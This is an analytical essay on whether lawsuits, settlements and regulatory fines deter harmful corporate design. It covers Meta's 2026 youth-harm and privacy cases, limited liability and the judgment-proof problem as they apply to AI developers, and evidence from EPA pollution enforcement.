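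In the Los Angeles case, a jury found that Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, had negligently designed their products in ways that contributed to a girl's mental health problems, and it awarded her $6 million. That award also looks trivial on its own, but thousands of similar claims are pending. If 3,000 of them succeeded at $4.2 million each, Meta would owe $12.6 billion. This kind of liability should matter most for design, because a safer product would injure fewer people and so lead to fewer claims.

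### The judge and the polluting factory

In August, in the second half of New Mexico's case against Meta, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that the company's platforms were a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares. He relied partly on an expert's estimate that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern they would not have had without social media. Meta's experts replied that studies did not settle whether social media causes such harm, but the judge thought their approach too narrow.

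The judge compared Meta to a polluting factory, an analogy that came from Meta's own lawyers. They had argued that a court can make a factory stop its emissions and cure the existing harm, but shouldn't demolish the factory, obstruct its production or make its owner treat unrelated illnesses far into the future. The judge agreed. In his version, the platforms are the factory, the content and advertising are its output, and psychological harm and the sexual exploitation of children are the pollution.

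The analogy let him hold Meta responsible for costs that fell on schools, hospitals and the police. It also led him to refuse much of what the state wanted. He did not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or the recommendation algorithms, although he agreed that they help make the apps hard for teenagers to put down. Meta was the only company before him, so restricting these features might have sent its users to competitors. He also thought the features were so closely tied to the presentation of content that restricting them might violate the First Amendment and Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. He refused to appoint an independent monitor because the state's proposed standards were so vague.

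Meta still has to change its products in New Mexico. For users under 18, it must stop most notifications at night and during school hours, hide like counts unless a parent agrees to show them, and limit use of Facebook and Instagram to a combined 90 hours a month. It may not recommend minors' accounts to adults they aren't connected to.

The judge also ordered Meta to prevent minors in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised conversations with its AI chatbots, and to stop adults from using the chatbots to simulate such conversations with a minor. Meta professed surprise that users did not use the chatbots as instructed, though it had told the court at length how often teenagers got around its safety tools. The judge thought Meta should have expected misuse. Courts may give the same answer to other AI developers who argue that a user ignored the rules.

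The state had asked for a $953 million fund (Koch, 2026, *New Mexico seeks massive penalty from Meta*). Biedscheid limited the spending to five years instead of the 15 that the state's expert had proposed, and reduced it further because other social media companies had contributed to the harm. Of the $567 million, $420 million is for treatment. An analysis by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared his order to the clean-up of a toxic waste site. But Meta owes the same amount whether or not it keeps autoplay, so the fund itself gives it no reason to remove the feature.

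The judgment contains some evidence that litigation changed the design. The judge found that Meta had significantly improved its protections for teenagers during the case. Meta made these improvements before it had paid New Mexico anything, but it also faced other lawsuits and political pressure in those years, so they can't all be attributed to New Mexico's suit. The judge barred Meta from weakening the protections for five years, a period that pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. On addictive use, he largely adopted measures that Meta itself had proposed.

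### The settlement with the states

Later in August Meta settled with almost every other state. The parties announced the settlement eight days after a federal trial began in Oakland, California, on 18 August. In that suit, 29 states accused Meta of designing features to drive compulsive use, misleading the public and illegally collecting data from children under 13.

Sources differ on the settlement total. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) gives up to $17 billion, *Meta’s $17.1 billion settlement will be over 12-times larger* (Hong, 2026) gives $17.1 billion, and Meta (2026) announced about $18 billion. Most of the gap comes from a separate $1 billion settlement with Texas that Meta included in its total, according to a report on the brokerage site Webull.

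Only about $12.7 billion of the $18 billion is certain. Meta will owe the other $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections and make matching payments. Those protections would make it harder for teenagers to switch to a less restricted app.

The federal judge approved the deal with the 29 states the day it was announced, as reported in Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Some later articles still described it as awaiting approval.

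Carolina Rossini, a technology policy scholar at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, estimates in *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (2026) that the payments amount to roughly 1% of Meta's expected revenue over the decade. If anything, this is too high. Even with no growth from its third-quarter 2026 rate, Meta would take in about $2.6 trillion in ten years, and $17 billion is about 0.7% of that. In any case, a payment's share of revenue is a poor guide to whether it deters harm.

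The settlement provides far less per resident than New Mexico's awards. The states and territories in the settlement have about 310 million residents, so even the full $18 billion comes to less than $60 a person, spread over ten years. New Mexico's first two awards come to about $450 a person. The settling states gave up the chance of a much larger award in return for guaranteed payment and a nationwide redesign, and they avoided years of appeals.

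Rossini considers the redesign more important than the money. Under the agreement, Meta will limit users under 18 to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram and block both apps for them between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta will also mute most notifications during school hours and hide like counts. Rossini stresses that these are defaults, so they protect teenagers whose families never open the settings menu.

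The terms are weaker for the features central to the lawsuit. Teenagers can turn off autoplay and the algorithmic personalisation of their feed, but both stay on unless they or their parents turn them off. Direct messages are exempt from the time limits. Meta has committed to the daily limit and the night-time block for five years, or ten if YouTube and TikTok join. An independent auditor will check compliance for only five years.

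Other matters fall outside the settlement. Florida and New Mexico did not join it. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes that the agreement doesn't directly affect the thousands of suits by individuals and school districts. EPIC, a privacy group, also wants limits on how Meta uses data. None of the terms in Meta's announcement concerns its AI chatbots. Meta continues to deny wrongdoing, and because the trial stopped early, some of the internal evidence will never become public.

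Meta paid and also agreed to change its products, under the threat of penalties far larger than the sum it paid. The states had argued that these could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Nobody knows yet whether the new defaults will reduce use or teenagers will get around them. Meta left its revenue forecast unchanged when it announced the deal, which suggests that it did not expect to lose much in the short run. However, that forecast covered only the quarter then under way, and Meta had yet to introduce most of the changes.

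### The $25 billion privacy penalty

The largest sum came from a 2021 suit unrelated to teenagers, in which New Mexico accused Meta of misleading Facebook users about who could see their data and how the company handled hate speech and misinformation. The suit followed the revelation that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had harvested data from millions of users. Meta had already paid the US Federal Trade Commission $5 billion in 2020 to settle an inquiry that covered the same events.

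In *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*, Knauth and Novak Jones (2026) explain how the penalty was calculated. On 25 September a jury found that 26 statements by Meta and its leaders were misleading. It multiplied the statements by their potential audience in New Mexico to get more than 43 million violations. Judge Francis Mathew could have imposed up to $5,000 for each violation, or more than $219 billion in total. The state asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, and Meta argued for no more than $3.45 billion. On 21 October the judge chose $25 billion, or about $570 per violation.

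Most of the difference between this penalty and the one in March came from how the juries counted. The March jury counted young people influenced by Meta's failure to inform. The September jury counted everyone who might have seen a statement, once for each statement. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, asked, "How many times can a single person be duped by the same entity?" Other experts expect Meta to argue on appeal that the judge should have counted only people who actually saw the statements. If Meta loses in the state courts, it could ask the US Supreme Court to find the penalty unconstitutionally excessive.

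A penalty of this size can frighten other companies, but it is a poor incentive for safer design. Meta was penalized for its statements, so it could avoid another penalty by changing them without changing the product. Companies can also hardly estimate their expected liability in advance, since the same $5,000 maximum produced $375 million in one trial and a possible $219 billion in another. A cautious company may respond by taking extra care, but an optimistic one may assume that a higher court will reduce or overturn the penalty.

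### What the share price can show

Critics sometimes cite the stock market as proof that such payments don't matter. Fortune noted that investors seemed unconcerned by the August judgment in after-hours trading. The October order is a better test because the news was out nearly two hours before the market closed, with ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) online by 2:04 p.m. in New York. Meta's shares still ended the day up 0.47%, according to 정 (2026), in *메타 3분기 매출 26% 늘었지만⋯소송 비용에 순익 부진*.

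The shares rose by about 6.7% more that evening, and some reports quote this larger move. But Meta had just reported higher quarterly revenue than analysts expected, so the evening's rise is very weak evidence of the penalty's effect.

Even the closing price doesn't show that investors thought $25 billion was unimportant. A share price responds to the difference between the news and what investors expected. Investors had known about the 43 million violations for almost four weeks, and they knew that the state was seeking at least $35 billion. Suppose they had expected Meta to pay $15 billion after appeals, and the ruling lowered that estimate to $12 billion. Meta's value would rise by $3 billion on the day a judge ordered it to pay $25 billion. Some of the bad news about teenagers was also old by 2026, since Meta (2025) had warned investors the previous October that the coming youth trials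 might result in a material loss.

A rising share price also can't show that the design will stay the same. Suppose investors expect a company to pay $40 billion and keep its product unchanged. It then settles for $17 billion and agrees to a redesign that will cost $15 billion in future profit. The total cost is $32 billion, so the company's value rises by $8 billion even though it will change the product. A falling share price is equally poor evidence of a coming redesign, because investors might expect more fines.

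### How a payment passes through the accounts

Under American accounting rules, a company deducts a loss from a lawsuit from its profit once the loss is probable and it can reasonably estimate the amount, often long before it pays. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta took a $9.89 billion charge for its settlement with the states. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) reports that Meta's operating profit was $12.99 billion and would have been about $22.88 billion without the charge. Because of the charge, operating profit fell 37% instead of rising 11%.

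That is a large loss for one quarter, but the way it is presented makes it easy to disregard. Newsquawk's *Meta (META) to pay USD 18bln over 10 years*, a note for traders, describes a familiar pattern in which companies announce a big total, take the charge at once, and leave their underlying forecasts unchanged. Analysts typically exclude the charge when they judge how the business is doing. Patton (2026) takes this view of the quarter in the title *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*.

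Instalments make the payment cheaper as well as less noticeable. Over ten years, Meta will pay the $12.7 billion it is certain to owe, and its $9.89 billion charge is roughly what those payments are worth today at an interest rate of 5%. If the instalments are equal, Meta will pay about $1.3 billion a year, compared with the $135 billion or more it expects to spend on data centres and other capital projects in 2026.

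Like the New Mexico fund, the instalments will stay the same however safe Facebook and Instagram become, so they give Meta no reason to improve the design. Meta's present incentives come from the settlement's terms, which a court can enforce, and from the lawsuits it still faces.

Insurance can spread the cost further, but liability policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, and some states, including California, do not let companies insure against punitive damages. Where a policy does cover the harm, the company has little reason to install a safeguard unless the insurer charges a higher premium without it.

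An American company can generally deduct damages that it pays to private plaintiffs, including punitive damages, as a business expense. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21%, a deductible award of $100 million costs the company $79 million after tax. Section 162(f) of the tax code, which Congress tightened in 2017, generally bars a company from deducting money that it pays to a government, or at a government's direction, over a violation or possible violation of the law. The main exception is for restitution, repairing damage and coming into compliance, and the court order or settlement must identify the payment as being for one of those purposes.

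Meta therefore can't deduct the $375 million penalty, but it could ordinarily deduct what it owes the girl in Los Angeles. The $567 million fund is harder to classify because it pays for treating the harm and the judge imposed it in addition to the penalty.

The deduction for damages subsidizes unsafe design less than it appears to, because a company can usually deduct what it spends on safety too. In the earlier example, a $40 million safeguard prevents $70 million of harm a year. If the company can deduct both the safeguard and the damages, tax lowers both costs by the same proportion, so the safeguard is still worth installing only if the company would otherwise pay for at least 57% of the harm. If the company would instead pay penalties that it can't deduct, the safeguard costs $31.6 million after tax while the penalties cost the full amount, and the break-even share falls to about 45%.

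Meta seems to have received little tax relief on the states' settlement. It earned $3.83 a share in the quarter and told investors it would have earned $7.40 without the charge. Across its roughly 2.6 billion shares, the difference is about $9.2 billion after tax, $0.7 billion less than the charge itself. A full deduction at the federal rate would have saved Meta about $2.1 billion. Spending on safer products is generally deductible, so most of the settlement seems to have cost Meta more per dollar than such spending would have.

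## How can harm fail to reach the parent company's assets?

Meta, which earned the profits, pays its own penalties and settlements. But a rich company can avoid paying for harm when a subsidiary causes it. The victims may win in court against a subsidiary that can't pay, while the parent, which could, owes them nothing.

People who say that companies "absorb" liability may mean that a company pays the award and keeps its design, or that it can't pay the award. The two problems need different remedies. A larger award may persuade a company that can pay it to change its design, but it has no effect on a company that already can't pay a smaller one.

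### Limited liability inside a corporate group

Suppose a parent worth $300 billion puts $500 million into a subsidiary that sells a risky product. The product injures people, who win $2 billion in damages. The subsidiary hands over what it has and goes out of business. The parent loses its $500 million and keeps everything else, so at least $1.5 billion of the damages goes unpaid.

The usual defence of limited liability is that without it, an accident at a company could cost ordinary shareholders their homes. Few people would then buy shares, and those who did would have to keep a close watch on every company they part-owned. The American legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued in 1985 that many of the benefits of limited liability disappear when the shareholder is a parent company, which monitors its subsidiary anyway.

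Courts still apply the rule to parents. They pierce the veil mainly when an owner has misused the subsidiary, for instance to commit fraud, or has ignored the separation by mixing the two companies' money and records, though the details vary by state. Ordinary control is not enough, so a parent may appoint the directors, approve large purchases and set profit targets without becoming liable. Plaintiffs often argue that the parent gave the subsidiary too little money for the risks it ran. Jonathan Macey and Joshua Mitts reviewed the case law in 2014 and concluded that this argument rarely, if ever, persuades a court by itself.

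### The judgment-proof problem

A company with few assets also has less reason to spend money on safety. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person can lose no more than $30,000, so liability gives them no more reason to be careful than if the harm were $30,000.

Suppose an AI product could cause an accident that does $5 billion of harm, and a $20 million safeguard would cut the chance of the accident from 2% to 0.5%. A parent company liable for all the harm would install the safeguard, but a subsidiary with $500 million of assets would not.

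| | Parent liable for everything | Subsidiary with $500m |
|---|---|---|
| Most it can lose in the accident | $5bn | $500m |
| Expected cost without the safeguard | 2% × $5bn = $100m | 2% × $500m = $10m |
| Expected cost with the safeguard | $20m + $25m = $45m | $20m + $2.5m = $22.5m |
| Cheaper choice | Install | Skip |

The safeguard costs $20 million and prevents $75 million of expected harm, but the subsidiary skips it because nine-tenths of the harm would fall on other people. The subsidiary would need assets of about $1.33 billion before the safeguard paid for itself.

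A rich parent company makes deterrence stronger, provided that victims can reach its money. In this example, the parent installs the safeguard because it has more to lose. Punitive damages are no substitute for access to the parent's money, because if the court tripled the award to $15 billion, the subsidiary would still lose only $500 million.

The example leaves out some of the parent's possible losses. If the subsidiary's future profits make it worth $3 billion, the parent could lose all of that in a bankruptcy, and the safeguard would be worth installing. An accident might also put customers off the parent's other products. But the parent decides how much money stays in the subsidiary. It can take profits out as dividends, or have the subsidiary borrow against its equipment, which gives the lender first claim on that equipment if the subsidiary fails.

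Limited assets can also keep a company in a business that does more harm than good. Shavell imagines an electric utility that has only $100 million to lose and so builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage. In the AI example, suppose the product earns $40 million before the costs of safety and accidents. Even with the safeguard, those costs come to $45 million, so society would be better off without the product. The subsidiary sells it anyway, without the safeguard, and expects to keep $30 million.

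Shavell finds that limited assets reduce care less under negligence than under strict liability, because the safeguard would save the company all of its expected liability instead of three-quarters. A subsidiary with just over $1 billion in assets would install the safeguard if a court would find it negligent not to, but one with $500 million still would not.

Insurance could cover harm that a company can't afford to pay for, but a company with few assets has little reason to buy it. Someone with $30,000 in assets who insured against $100,000 of harm would spend 70% of the premium covering losses they would never have had to pay. This is one argument for making insurance compulsory, as most American states already do for car owners.

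### *United States v. Bestfoods*

Under the US Superfund law of 1980, anyone who "owned or operated" a polluting site may have to pay to clean it up. The Supreme Court case *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998) concerned industrial waste from a chemical plant in Michigan. The subsidiary that ran the plant, Ott Chemical, no longer existed, so the government sued its former parent, CPC International, which later took the name Bestfoods.

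The trial judge held CPC liable because it had chosen Ott's board and filled its senior posts with CPC officials, and because another CPC official had helped shape Ott's environmental policy. The Supreme Court thought the judge had focused too much on the relationship between the two companies and too little on who ran the plant. It ruled unanimously that a parent is liable if a court can pierce the corporate veil, or if the parent itself operated the polluting plant. To count as an operator, the parent must have managed or directed work related to the waste, or decisions about complying with environmental rules. The Court sent the case back for a closer look at the role of the official who had helped shape Ott's environmental policy.

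Parents can therefore reduce their risk of liability by staying out of a subsidiary's decisions about waste. That may be bad for safety if the parent has the better engineers.

### What polluting plants did after the ruling

*Bestfoods* changed the law in only part of the United States, which allowed researchers to estimate its effect. Before the ruling, federal appeals courts in seven regions made parent companies pay if they controlled a subsidiary or, in three of those regions, merely had the power to control it. Courts in the other four regions already required plaintiffs to pierce the corporate veil. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared subsidiaries' plants in the two groups of regions before and after the ruling. Each group had about half the plants.

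The study used the plants' own reports to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from 1994 to 2003, which list how many pounds of each toxic chemical a plant released. It focused on releases into the ground, the main target of Superfund clean-ups. The main comparison controlled for anything that affected all of one parent's plants, or all users of one chemical, in a given year.

Where parent companies gained protection from liability for their subsidiaries, the subsidiaries' plants increased toxic emissions into the ground by 5% to 9% over the next five years, relative to other plants. The increase was about 17% for plants with publicly traded parents. Emissions of chemicals known to harm people rose about as much as emissions of other chemicals.

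The plants seem to have done less to prevent pollution. Akey and Appel found that changes to the production process that reduce pollution, such as modifying equipment, fell by about 15% to 17%. Simpler measures, such as better record-keeping and maintenance schedules, did not change significantly.

The researchers also tested other explanations:

- **Higher production.** Output and employment hardly changed, so the plants were not polluting more simply because they were making more.
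- **Regional events.** A local boom or a change in public attitudes should also have affected plants without a parent company, but those plants did not pollute more. The two groups of subsidiaries' plants had followed similar trends before the ruling, and plants in neighbouring states on either side of the legal divide gave similar results.
- **Moving pollution between plants.** The increase remained when the researchers added up each parent's emissions of a chemical across all its plants.

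The rise was concentrated among subsidiaries with poor credit scores. This fits the theory, because a parent's liability matters only when the subsidiary can't pay. Akey and Appel advise caution because the plants in these smaller groups also differed in other ways.

The ruling may also have raised parent companies' share prices. Around the oral argument in March 1998, shares in parents with many affected plants rose by about 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points more than those of other parents. The gain appears only when the researchers count at least five trading days after the argument, so other news could have contributed to it. They found no gain when the Court announced its decision in June, which they explain by suggesting that investors had already guessed the result from the judges' questions.

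The 5% to 9% estimate is less reliable than it looks. More than four-fifths of the entries show no ground emissions. To handle these zeros, Akey and Appel added one to every entry and took the logarithm, a common practice. On that scale, an increase from 0 to 10 pounds counts as much as one from 1,000 to about 11,000 pounds.

Poisson regression, an alternative method that models the average number of pounds directly, estimates a fall of about 5% on the same data instead of a rise of about 5%. The margin of error runs from a fall of roughly a quarter to a rise of roughly a quarter. But *Handling Sparse Non-negative Data in Finance* (Capponi and Qu, 2025) shows that Poisson regression can itself perform poorly when data contain many zeros and vary unevenly.

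The study therefore doesn't establish that total pollution rose. It gives better evidence that plants took less care, because that result depends only on whether a plant took a preventive measure, which avoids the problem with pounds and logarithms.

### Johnson & Johnson's talc claims

A parent can also create a subsidiary after the harm has happened. By 2021 Johnson & Johnson (J&J) faced tens of thousands of lawsuits from people who said its talc products, including its baby powder, had given them cancer. J&J used a Texas law that lets one company divide into several. Mayer Brown's *Opinion Alert* (2023) explains that a new company called LTL Management received the old talc liabilities and some funding agreements, but no operating business. LTL filed for bankruptcy in October 2021 and asked the court to block talc lawsuits against J&J as well. Lawyers call this manoeuvre the "Texas two-step".

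When a company files for bankruptcy, lawsuits against it halt and the claims go before one judge. A settlement plan can also bind people who voted against it. J&J wanted these advantages without putting its own business through bankruptcy.

In January 2023 a federal appeals court dismissed LTL's bankruptcy case because LTL was not in financial distress. J&J had given it the right to draw as much as $61.5 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *J&J Bankruptcy Ruling Knocks Money Deal in ‘Texas Two-Step’* (2023). The court described the arrangement as "not unlike an ATM disguised as a contract" (Reorg, 2023). A company that funds such a subsidiary generously may leave it too healthy for bankruptcy, but if it provides too little, creditors can accuse it of moving assets out of their reach.

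A second bankruptcy also failed, and J&J tried a third time with a new subsidiary, Red River Talc. pharmaphorum's *Third time not so lucky in J&J's bid to end talc liability* reports about 60,000 lawsuits and a proposed settlement of around $8 billion. Judge Christopher Lopez of Houston dismissed the case on 31 March 2025.

One obstacle was a 2024 Supreme Court ruling on Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin. It barred bankruptcy courts from releasing third parties, such as a debtor's owners, from claims without the claimants' consent. The judge refused to make an exception for J&J, according to the law firm Cadwalader (2025), which thinks the decision will make it much harder for parent companies to settle mass claims through a subsidiary's bankruptcy. The judge also objected to how J&J's side had collected votes for the plan. The American Bankruptcy Institute quotes his complaint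 that thousands of claimants had an unreasonably short time to vote, in an effort to reach 75% support "at any cost".

J&J's shares fell 7.6% after the ruling, which suggests that investors had expected the bankruptcy to save the company money or at least end the uncertainty. In July 2026 J&J agreed to pay an estimated $5.5 billion to settle about 76,000 ovarian cancer lawsuits, an average of about $72,000 each (Revell, 2026, *Johnson & Johnson agrees to pay $5.5B to settle talc lawsuits*). The courts had kept J&J's own assets within the claimants' reach, but it is not clear that the claimants got more as a result, because the failed plan offered a larger total. The two deals may differ in which claims they cover and how quickly they pay.

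J&J had already announced in 2020 that it would stop selling talc baby powder in the United States, so these bankruptcies could not have made the product safer. They matter for deterrence because other companies learn from them. If a solvent company could reliably leave its liabilities in a subsidiary, it would expect to pay less for future harm. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) provides some evidence that the reverse also holds. It found that some financially weak companies polluted less after a 2008 ruling made certain clean-up duties harder to escape in bankruptcy.

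### AI developers and their owners

Some leading AI developers belong to very rich corporate groups. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, which made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, and Meta develops its own models. Google is legally a subsidiary of Alphabet, but it holds most of the group's business, so someone who won a lawsuit against Google would have little need to collect from Alphabet itself.

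OpenAI and Anthropic have rich investors rather than a rich parent company. A non-profit foundation controls OpenAI's main company, and Microsoft held about 27% of that company after a reorganisation in October 2025. Amazon and Google have both invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. Limited liability protects these investors as it would a parent, so a judgment against OpenAI could wipe out Microsoft's stake but would not reach Microsoft's other assets. Microsoft could still be liable for harm from its own products that use OpenAI's models.

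The difference matters little for lawsuits over individual deaths. If 300 families each won $10 million from OpenAI, it would owe $3 billion. Investors have valued the company at hundreds of billions of dollars, so it could probably raise that much even if it didn't have the cash. The difference would matter more for an award of $100 billion. Alphabet might pay that out of a year or two of profits, while a younger developer would have to persuade investors to put in new money that would go straight to its victims.

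A rich group could still put its riskiest AI products into a subsidiary with little money. This would give the parent only limited protection, because a company is liable for its own negligence. If the parent's engineers had trained the model and the subsidiary only sold it, victims could sue the parent directly, without piercing the corporate veil. To avoid that liability, the parent would have to move the engineers and the safety decisions to the subsidiary too. The law would then favour a parent that stayed out of its subsidiary's operations, as in *Bestfoods*.

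### Contracts with deployers and users

Developers can also shift liability by contract. Their standard terms commonly require business customers to reimburse them for claims arising from the customers' use of the model. This helps the developer less when the customer has little money.

Suppose another firm builds the homework app on an OpenAI model and has $2 million, and the family of an injured child wins $10 million. If only the app's maker is liable, the family can collect at most $2 million and OpenAI pays nothing. If the court holds both companies liable for the whole sum, the family can collect all $10 million from OpenAI. OpenAI can then demand reimbursement under its contract with the app's maker, but it will recover at most $2 million. The family's right to sue OpenAI therefore affects OpenAI's incentives far more than the contract does.

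If the customer were a large bank, the contract would shift the full $10 million to the bank. This would not necessarily make the model less safe, because a bank that expects to pay for accidents can insist on a safer model or a lower price. But the bank can do this only if it can judge how risky the model is, which is hard for an outsider.

Terms of service can also limit what users can claim. They often cap damages at roughly what the user has paid for the service, which may be nothing, and send disputes to private arbitration. Courts do not always enforce such terms, particularly when someone has died or suffered serious injury. In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive overrides them for the injuries it covers. They also can't bind people who never accepted them, such as a pensioner who loses her savings to a fraudster using the developer's chatbot.

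### Harm larger than the whole company

Some disasters could exhaust the assets of even a rich parent company. Shavell listed explosions, oil spills and drugs with harmful side effects among the dangers that could ruin large enterprises. An AI system that helped someone start a pandemic, or that disabled a country's power grid for weeks, could do more damage than any developer could pay for, making even the largest developer judgment-proof.

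To see how this affects a company's priorities, suppose a group with $500 billion to lose faces four separate risks, each with an expected harm of $100 million a year.

| Harm if it happens | Chance per year | Expected harm | Group's expected liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn | 1 in 10 | $100m | $100m |
| $500bn | 1 in 5,000 | $100m | $100m |
| $5 trillion | 1 in 50,000 | $100m | $10m |
| $50 trillion | 1 in 500,000 | $100m | $1m |

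To avoid liability, the group would spend up to $100 million a year to eliminate the first risk, but no more than $1 million to eliminate the last. Society should be willing to spend at least $100 million to eliminate either. So liability gives the group the least reason to prevent the largest harm, even if courts work perfectly and every victim sues.

The true gap is probably wider. Most of an AI company's market value comes from expected future profits. After a catastrophe, customers might leave and governments might shut the product down, so a company worth $500 billion the day before might have only a small fraction of that left for victims. The worst disasters might also leave no working courts in which to sue.

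The cap on liability matters less when one precaution guards against accidents of every size. Suppose better monitoring would cost $30 million a year and halve all four risks. The group would buy it even if it considered only the $1 billion accidents, because halving their risk would save $50 million in expected liability. The same monitoring would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. But smaller accidents give the group no reason to take precautions that help only in the extreme case, such as refusing to release a model that could design a pathogen.

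A company's managers also have reasons besides lawsuits to fear a catastrophe. They and their families could be among the victims, and their shareholders would lose money on other investments too. These motives may be strong in someone who thinks disaster is likely, but they do much less to restrain a founder who is overconfident or believes a rival will build the same system anyway.

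## What have environmental penalties done to polluters?

American regulators have fined polluters for half a century, and economists can use factories' discharge records to check how the factories responded. Some small fines had large effects, yet one of the country's most respected companies released a toxic chemical for six decades and eventually paid more than $1 billion. The likelihood and speed of a penalty seem to have mattered more than its size.

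### How the EPA calculates a penalty

A fine works like a fee if a company can pay it and still profit from the violation. The EPA tries to prevent this. Its *Calculation of the Economic Benefit of Noncompliance* states that a civil penalty should at least recapture the economic benefit of breaking the law. The framework in EPA (1984) adds a "gravity" amount based on the seriousness of the violation.

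The benefit usually comes from delayed and avoided costs. Suppose a factory installs a $1 million water treatment unit three years late, and the unit costs $200,000 a year to run. The factory still buys the unit, so its gain on the purchase is only what it earned on the $1 million in the meantime. It never pays the running costs for those three years, so it keeps all of that money. If the factory earns 8% a year on its money, the gain, ignoring tax and inflation, is as follows.

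| Source of the gain | Calculation | Value after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the unit late | $1m × (1.08³ − 1) | $260,000 |
| Never paying the running costs | $200,000 × (1.08² + 1.08 + 1) | $649,000 |
| Total | | $909,000 |

If the factory pays the penalty two years after that, its gain grows to about $1.06 million. EPA staff calculate this gain with a computer model called BEN. They enter the cost of complying and the dates of the violation, eventual compliance and penalty payment, according to EPA's *Penalty and Financial Models*.

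Like disgorgement, a penalty that only recaptures the benefit is too small to deter, because the EPA doesn't catch every violator. If b is the benefit and q the chance of being caught, breaking the law stops being profitable when the gravity sum is at least

b(1 − q)/q.

For this factory, that is $1.06 million if the chance of being caught is 50%, and $3.18 million if it is 25%. The EPA bases the gravity sum mainly on how serious the violation is, so a minor violation that is easy to hide may still be profitable.

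Penalties can also grow the longer a violation lasts. In 2025 the maximum under the Clean Water Act was about $68,000 per day for each violation, or roughly $25 million for a year. The EPA rarely seeks the maximum, but the possibility gives a company a reason to settle. For hazardous waste, EPA's *RCRA Civil Penalty Policy* (2003) starts with an amount based on the seriousness of the violation, adds an amount for violations that last multiple days, adjusts the total to the case, and then adds what the company gained financially by violating the rules.

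Clean-up costs come on top of the penalties. Liability under the Superfund law is strict and usually joint and several, and it covers waste that companies dumped before Congress passed the law.

BEN leaves out a competitive advantage that matters for products. A company may break the law to win customers it would not otherwise have had, or to sell something it could not lawfully sell. The 1984 framework counts this advantage as part of the benefit, but EPA's *Enforcement Economic Models* notes that the agency's models don't calculate it.

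### How one fine affected other paper mills

Companies can learn what to expect from a regulator when it fines another company. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, measured this effect at 217 large American pulp, paper and paperboard mills. The mills had to report their discharges every month, and regulators inspected each one about once a year. The economists used records of two standard measures of water pollution from 1988 to 1996 to check whether mills broke their permit limits after a regulator had fined any mill in the same state.

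In the year after a mill was fined, the probability of a violation at mills across the state fell by about 64%. The effect weakened to about 27% in the second year. The other mills improved almost as much as the fined one. Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect.

Regulators recorded 423 violations but imposed only 24 fines, averaging $48,000. A mill could expect to pay about $2,700 per violation, a small sum for a large factory. Shimshack and Ward suggest that mills also had reason to fear bad publicity, worse relations with the regulator, and heavier penalties for repeated offences. Most mills could also comply without much difficulty, since they discharged on average only about a third of what their permits allowed.

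The mills may have responded mainly to learning that their regulator would fine anyone at all. Mills facing a fine 1% larger had only about 0.11% fewer violations, so the size of the fine seems to have mattered much less. At the Haifa day-care centres, by contrast, parents may have learned from a small fine that nothing worse would follow. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) quotes the environmental law scholar Michael Faure, who warns that too low a fine can teach a polluter the wrong lesson.

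The study rests on only a few fines. Regulators also impose fines after violations, so some of the improvement might have been a return to normal after a bad spell. But unexplained swings in violations faded within about three months, while fines came on average more than five months after the violation. The mills reported their own data, but Shimshack and Ward found no sign that they reported differently when an inspector was present, and employees who falsified reports risked prison.

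Gray and Shimshack (2011) reviewed mostly American evidence in *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement* and also found that inspections and penalties reduced later violations at the targeted company and elsewhere. Total emissions fell too, so polluters were doing more than moving from just above the legal limit to just below it.

*Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) cites a more recent study, by Nathan Atkinson in 2023, which found that legal fines do not deter pollution. This may be compatible with the earlier, more encouraging result if a new fine prevents some violations while many others remain profitable.

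### Higher penalties for repeat violators

Regulators can also get more deterrence from the same total in fines by saving the heaviest ones for companies that keep breaking the law. Suppose a factory could fix a recurring leak for $200,000. If a first violation costs $10,000 but a third would cost $500,000, the factory has good reason to fix the leak after the first fine. A uniform fine would have to be much larger than $10,000 to prompt the same repair, and it would also fall on companies that had one accident and promptly dealt with it.

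*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates how much this approach contributes to the enforcement of American air pollution law. The EPA designates persistent offenders as "high priority violators" and exposes them to high fines. The paper models how factories decide when to invest in cleaner equipment, knowing how the regulator will treat them if they don't. It fits the model to data on 107,705 plants, according to a summary by Figueiredo.

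If the EPA stopped treating repeat violators more harshly but collected the same total in fines, the model predicts that damage from pollution would rise by 164%. Preventing that increase through higher fines alone would require raising the total by 519%. These figures are simulated, because the EPA never made this change, and they depend on the model describing factories' investment decisions correctly. The underlying logic is still fairly robust, since a company that treats each fine as a separate fee will overlook the harsher penalties for repeat violations and underestimate the cost of continuing.

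### Whether polluters also lose their reputation

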